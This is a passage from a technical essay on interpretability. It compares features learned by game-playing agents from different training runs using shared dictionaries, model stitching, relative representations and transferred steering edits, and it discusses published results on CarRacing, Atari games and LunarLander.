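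The opposite error, in which the dictionary merges two different features into one, is harder to detect. Suppose agent A detects the coin, agent B detects the wall beside it, and the two objects appear together in 99% of the frames that contain either. A single feature with A's coin channels in one column and B's wall channels in the other would be almost as accurate as two separate features, and it would leave room for one more active feature. Training therefore favours merging them, and the dictionary would wrongly show that the agents share a feature. Levels with the coin moved away from the wall would reveal the error.

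Researchers should also put the two agents' activations on the same scale, because otherwise the agent with larger activations will dominate the training error.

A shared dictionary can also help identify which channels carry a feature, because each column lists how strongly each channel contributes. If the coin feature has one large entry in D_A and four in D_B, the concept has its own channel in agent A and is divided among four in agent B. If other features also have large entries in those four channels, the concept is mixed as well as divided.

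## Whether parts of one agent work inside another

Two agents can have channels that are active on the same frames but affect behavior differently. Suppose two CoinRun agents each have a channel that detects saws. In one agent, the next layer's weights turn the channel's activity into a jump, while in the other, the outgoing weights are close to zero, so the channel has almost no effect. Matching, regression and CKA would all rate the two agents as similar, because they compare activations and ignore the weights that follow. A more direct test of a feature's role is to put part of one trained agent into another and see whether the combined agent can still play.

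### Joining the halves of two agents

Researchers call this stitching. To test run B's early layers in run A, they:

1. cut both networks after the same layer, which splits each into an encoder E, which turns a frame into activations, and a controller C, which turns the activations into an action;
2. join the halves directly, so that the action is C_A(E_B(frame));
3. join them again through a linear map, so that the action is C_A(M·E_B(frame) + m), and fit only M and m while all other weights stay fixed;
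4. compare the scores of both joined agents with those of the originals.

*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) applies the method to networks trained for the same task. It defines the stitching penalty as the joined network's error minus the error of the network that supplied the later layers. It keeps the map simple so that the map can align the two sets of activations but not improve the model.

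A failed direct join does not show that the two runs learned different features, because the join can fail even when the features are identical. If run B is a copy of run A with its channels renumbered, run A's controller may receive the saw map on the input it uses for coins, and the agent may run into saws.

The fitted map can correct the order, but what a success means depends on how freely the map can combine channels. Take the earlier example, in which run A has one channel for coins and run B has one of four arrangements. If active channels are equally strong in both runs, run A's controller can receive at best:

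| Coin concept in run B | Reordering only | Rotation | Any linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relocated | the full coin signal | the full coin signal | the full coin signal |
| Mixed with saws | coins and saws together | the full coin signal | the full coin signal |
| Divided by background | coins on one background | all coins, at 71% strength | the full coin signal |
| Absent | nothing | nothing | nothing |

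Success with reordering alone would be strong evidence that the same features are in different channels, whereas a general linear map can show only that the information is linearly available from run B's encoder. The last row also assumes that run B has no other feature that could substitute for the coin. If its encoder detects the end wall, a linear map could use that signal in place of a coin signal on every ordinary level.

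It also matters which run supplies the channels and which supplies the controller. Run A's single coin channel isn't enough for a controller that needs separate signals for coins on light and dark backgrounds, unless other channels in run A detect the background.

### Describing a frame by its similarity to anchors

Another way to make the halves compatible is to stop passing channel values between them. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) introduced a method that describes each input by how similar it is to a fixed set of other inputs, called anchors. For anchor frames a₁ to a_K, the description of a frame x is

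r(x) = [cos(E(x), E(a₁)), …, cos(E(x), E(a_K))]

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two lists of activations. The controller takes these K numbers as its input, and they always come in the same order because the anchors do.

This example has two channels and three anchors. Run A's first channel responds to coins and its second to saws. Run B's channels are a rotation of run A's. Its first channel is 0.8 times the coin signal minus 0.6 times the saw signal, and its second is 0.6 times the coin signal plus 0.8 times the saw signal.

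| Frame | Activations in run A | Activations in run B | Cosine with the new frame, in both runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1 | (5, 0) | (4, 3) | 0.80 |
| Anchor 2 | (5, 5) | (1, 7) | 0.99 |
| Anchor 3 | (3, 4) | (0, 5) | 0.96 |
| New frame | (4, 3) | (1.4, 4.8) | |

Every frame has different activations in the two runs, but the new frame's description is (0.80, 0.99, 0.96) in both. A controller trained to use this description from run A can use it from run B without any fitting.

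Like CKA, the description doesn't change under rotation, so it can't distinguish a concept that has moved to another channel from one that is mixed across several. It can also differ between equivalent agents. If we doubled the strength of run A's coin channel and halved its outgoing weights, the original agent would play exactly as before, but the description would become (0.94, 0.99, 0.97).

### Joined agents in five games

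In *R3L*, Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) applied this method to agents that play from images. They wanted to save training time by reusing parts of agents, for example training for 13 hours instead of 52 to cover 16 combinations of graphics and task. Their main game was CarRacing, in which the agent drives around a randomly generated track seen from above. They split each network after its convolutional layers and trained the controllers on relative descriptions from the start.

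The anchors' activations change as the encoder trains, so the researchers smoothed them with a running average. Their printed formula gives the newest activations a weight of 0.999, which would do almost no smoothing. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) gives that weight to the old average instead, which averages over roughly the last 1,000 updates and fits the stated purpose better.

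In a second study, *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) used ordinary agents with no special training. They fitted a map to bring one encoder's activations on the anchor frames as close as possible to the other's. They also used LunarLander, a game in which the agent has to land a spacecraft gently.

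Both studies also combined parts trained with different graphics or tasks, but the scores below are for encoders and controllers trained on the same version of a game, where the training seed is the only intended difference. The Atari scores are for plain backgrounds.

| Game | Ordinary agents | Joined directly | Relative agents, intact | Relative agents, joined | Ordinary agents, joined by a map |
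|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarRacing, green grass | 829 | 175 | 832 | 781 | 822 |
| CarRacing, red grass | 854 | 43 | 797 | 776 | 807 |
| CarRacing, blue grass | 852 | 11 | 811 | 792 | 814 |
| Pong | 21 | −21 | 21 | 0 | |
| Boxing | 95 | −29 | 95 | 65 | |
| Breakout | 298 | 8 | 146 | 71 | |
| LunarLander, white background | 221 | −413 | | | 19 |
| LunarLander, red background | 192 | −403 | | | 33 |

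In CarRacing, the joined agents recovered almost the full score, so encoders from separate runs evidently supplied most of the information that each other's controllers needed to drive. The fitted map is the better evidence, because the relative agents had trained with shared anchors, which may have pushed their encoders towards a common form. These results count against the view that each run learns its own features, at least for this game and the last convolutional layer. They don't show whether concepts are relocated or mixed, since both methods tolerate rotation.

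Both studies used few runs. The 2024 study trained four seeds, which give 12 ways to pair an encoder with a controller from another run, but at most two of these pairings can be chosen without reusing a run. The 2025 study reports five seeds, but its CarRacing scores for direct joins and relative agents are identical to those in the earlier table, so they probably come from the same four seeds.

Direct joins also failed for agents trained on grass that changed colour between episodes. The joined agents scored between −67 and 13, so more varied training did not give the runs a common channel order.

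Changing the graphics along with the seed often did little further harm. With the fitted map, an encoder trained on green grass and a controller trained on blue grass scored 829. A distant camera was harder. An encoder trained on that view scored 714 with a green-grass controller, compared with 872 for intact agents trained on the same view. On a version of the task that penalises fast driving, intact relative agents scored only 624, while ordinary agents scored 996. A relative encoder from the standard task scored 268 with a controller trained on that version, and failures of this kind can't be attributed to the seed.

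### Why joined agents fail at some games

The joined agents average 0 in Pong, but the standard deviation is 20, almost the largest possible on a scale from −21 to 21. They must have won nearly every point in some games and lost nearly every point in others. The table doesn't show whether this depended on the pair of runs or varied between games played by the same pair.

Ricciardi and colleagues suggest that Atari games demand precision, while a car that drifts slightly can steer back. They offer a similar explanation for LunarLander, where a small error can end in a crash. Errors compound quickly. If a game has 100 moments at which one wrong action is fatal, an agent with a 1% chance of error at each moment survives all 100 only 37% of the time. The joined agent's mistakes also lead it to frames that neither original agent would often meet, where the map may fit badly.

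In LunarLander, parts of different agents worked poorly together even when their activations were similar. After alignment, Ricciardi and colleagues found mean cosine similarities of about 0.92 to 0.99 between matched frames in both CarRacing and LunarLander, compared with 0.23 to 0.30 without alignment. But the joined LunarLander agents scored 19 instead of 221. A cosine of 0.99 still leaves a perpendicular error of 14% of the activations' length, and at 0.92 the error is 39%. The landing fails if the controller uses that perpendicular part to determine the lander's tilt, but the error does no harm if the controller ignores it.

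A low game score could therefore mean either that the agents learned different features or that the map between them is slightly inaccurate. It would help to also report how often the joined agent chooses the same action as the intact one on a fixed set of frames.

### When the map does the work

High scores can also mislead, because a flexible map might make unrelated features work together. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that small image classifiers could reach high accuracy even when the encoder's layer came much later in its network than the layer it replaced. They suspect that the map produces activations that differ from those the later layers normally receive but happen to give the right answers.

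The results depend heavily on how researchers fit the map. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) distinguishes task loss matching, which trains the map to make the joined network succeed at its task, from direct matching, which only makes the activations agree. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, compared the two on ten image classifiers that differed only in their initial weights. They measured how often a layer's best partner in another network was the corresponding layer. This happened in 35% of cases with task loss matching. With direct matching, it happened in 66% of cases when they judged partners by the joined network's accuracy and in 92.5% when they judged them by how closely the activations agreed.

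Task loss matching failed an even simpler check. When Balogh and Jelasity used it to join layers of a single network, a layer's best match was itself only 64% of the time. They argue that training the map on the task creates unusual activations from which the later layers still produce correct answers.

In game agents, a map trained on reward is also suspect because it could make the join succeed even if the encoder had learned nothing. Norton's Pong agents reached nearly expert scores with random filters, because the trained dense layers could extract what they needed. A large map trained on reward could do some of that extraction. The CarRacing and LunarLander maps avoid this problem because they were fitted only to activations.

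Neither study by Ricciardi and colleagues reports a comparison with an untrained encoder, which their results still need. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proposes joining a randomly initialised network to measure how much the map itself learns. If an untrained CarRacing encoder scored 700 after the same fitting, the trained encoders' score of 822 would be weak evidence of shared features. It would be much stronger evidence if the untrained encoder scored near zero.

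They don't report a join restricted to reordering and rescaling channels either, which is the one that could separate relocated concepts from mixed ones. In the 2025 study, the map acts on the flattened output of the convolutional layers, so it can also move information from one part of the screen to another. Balogh and Jelasity apply the same channel weights at every position, which rules this out and leaves far fewer numbers to fit. (A researcher who wants to allow for maps shifted by a cell can add the shift separately.)

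As with regression, researchers should also hold out levels, taking the anchor frames from some and playing the test games on others.

Direct matching, however, can be too strict, because it penalises errors that would not affect the later layers. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) points this out and proposes fitting the map so that activations in the later layers, up to the last hidden one, match those of the intact network.

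### Carrying an edit from one run to another

Joining whole layers tests all their features at once. To test a single concept, a researcher could take an edit that works in one run, such as removing the buzzsaw direction, and apply it to another run. A limited search found no study that transferred a channel edit or steering direction between runs of the same game agent.

The cheese vectors in the Maze experiments come closest to a part moved from one agent to another, but the researchers recomputed them for each agent. Even with its own vector, each agent didn't always respond the same way. Turner found that in one maze, adding the vector made the agent trained on a 6 by 6 region seek the cheese more, but did not have this effect on the main agent.

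A direction applied unchanged to another run should usually fail, for the same reason that a direct join does. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) tested this with language models trained from different seeds. In a small model, one steering vector worked almost equally well in other runs, because output weights shared by all the runs fixed its direction. In the larger Pythia-70m, three vectors changed the outputs of other runs 1.8 to 10 times as much as those of the run they came from. This measures only the size of the change, which may not have been the intended one.

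A fitted map can translate the direction first. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), another study of language models, explains that a direction for changing activations and a direction for reading them need different translations. If M maps run A's activations to run B's, and N is a separately fitted map from B to A, then

- a direction v that someone adds to run A's activations becomes Mv in run B;
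- a probe w that reads run A's activations becomes Nᵀw, because w·(N h_B) = (Nᵀw)·h_B.

Suppose run B's coin channel is twice as strong as run A's. A coin signal taken from A must be doubled to have the same effect when added in B, while a probe's weight on the channel must be halved. If the map between the runs is a pure rotation, both rules give the same direction. The buzzsaw edit in CoinRun needs both rules because it measures how much activity lies along a direction and then subtracts that amount.

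*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses controls that such a test would need. It maps directions between language and vision models with a rotation fitted on some concepts and tested on others. It compares each mapped direction with the receiving model's own direction for the concept, a random direction, and a direction mapped by a rotation fitted to shuffled pairs.

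The outcome would be easy to measure in CoinRun, because removing the buzzsaw direction from the original agent raised its saw collisions and barely affected its other failures. A researcher could fit a map from the original agent to a second run without using any saw frames, use it to transfer the edit, and count collisions on new levels. If only saw collisions rose, and by about as much as they do after removing the second run's own saw direction, the feature would have the same role in both runs. Repeating the test with a map that only reorders and rescales channels would show whether the feature had simply moved to different channels.
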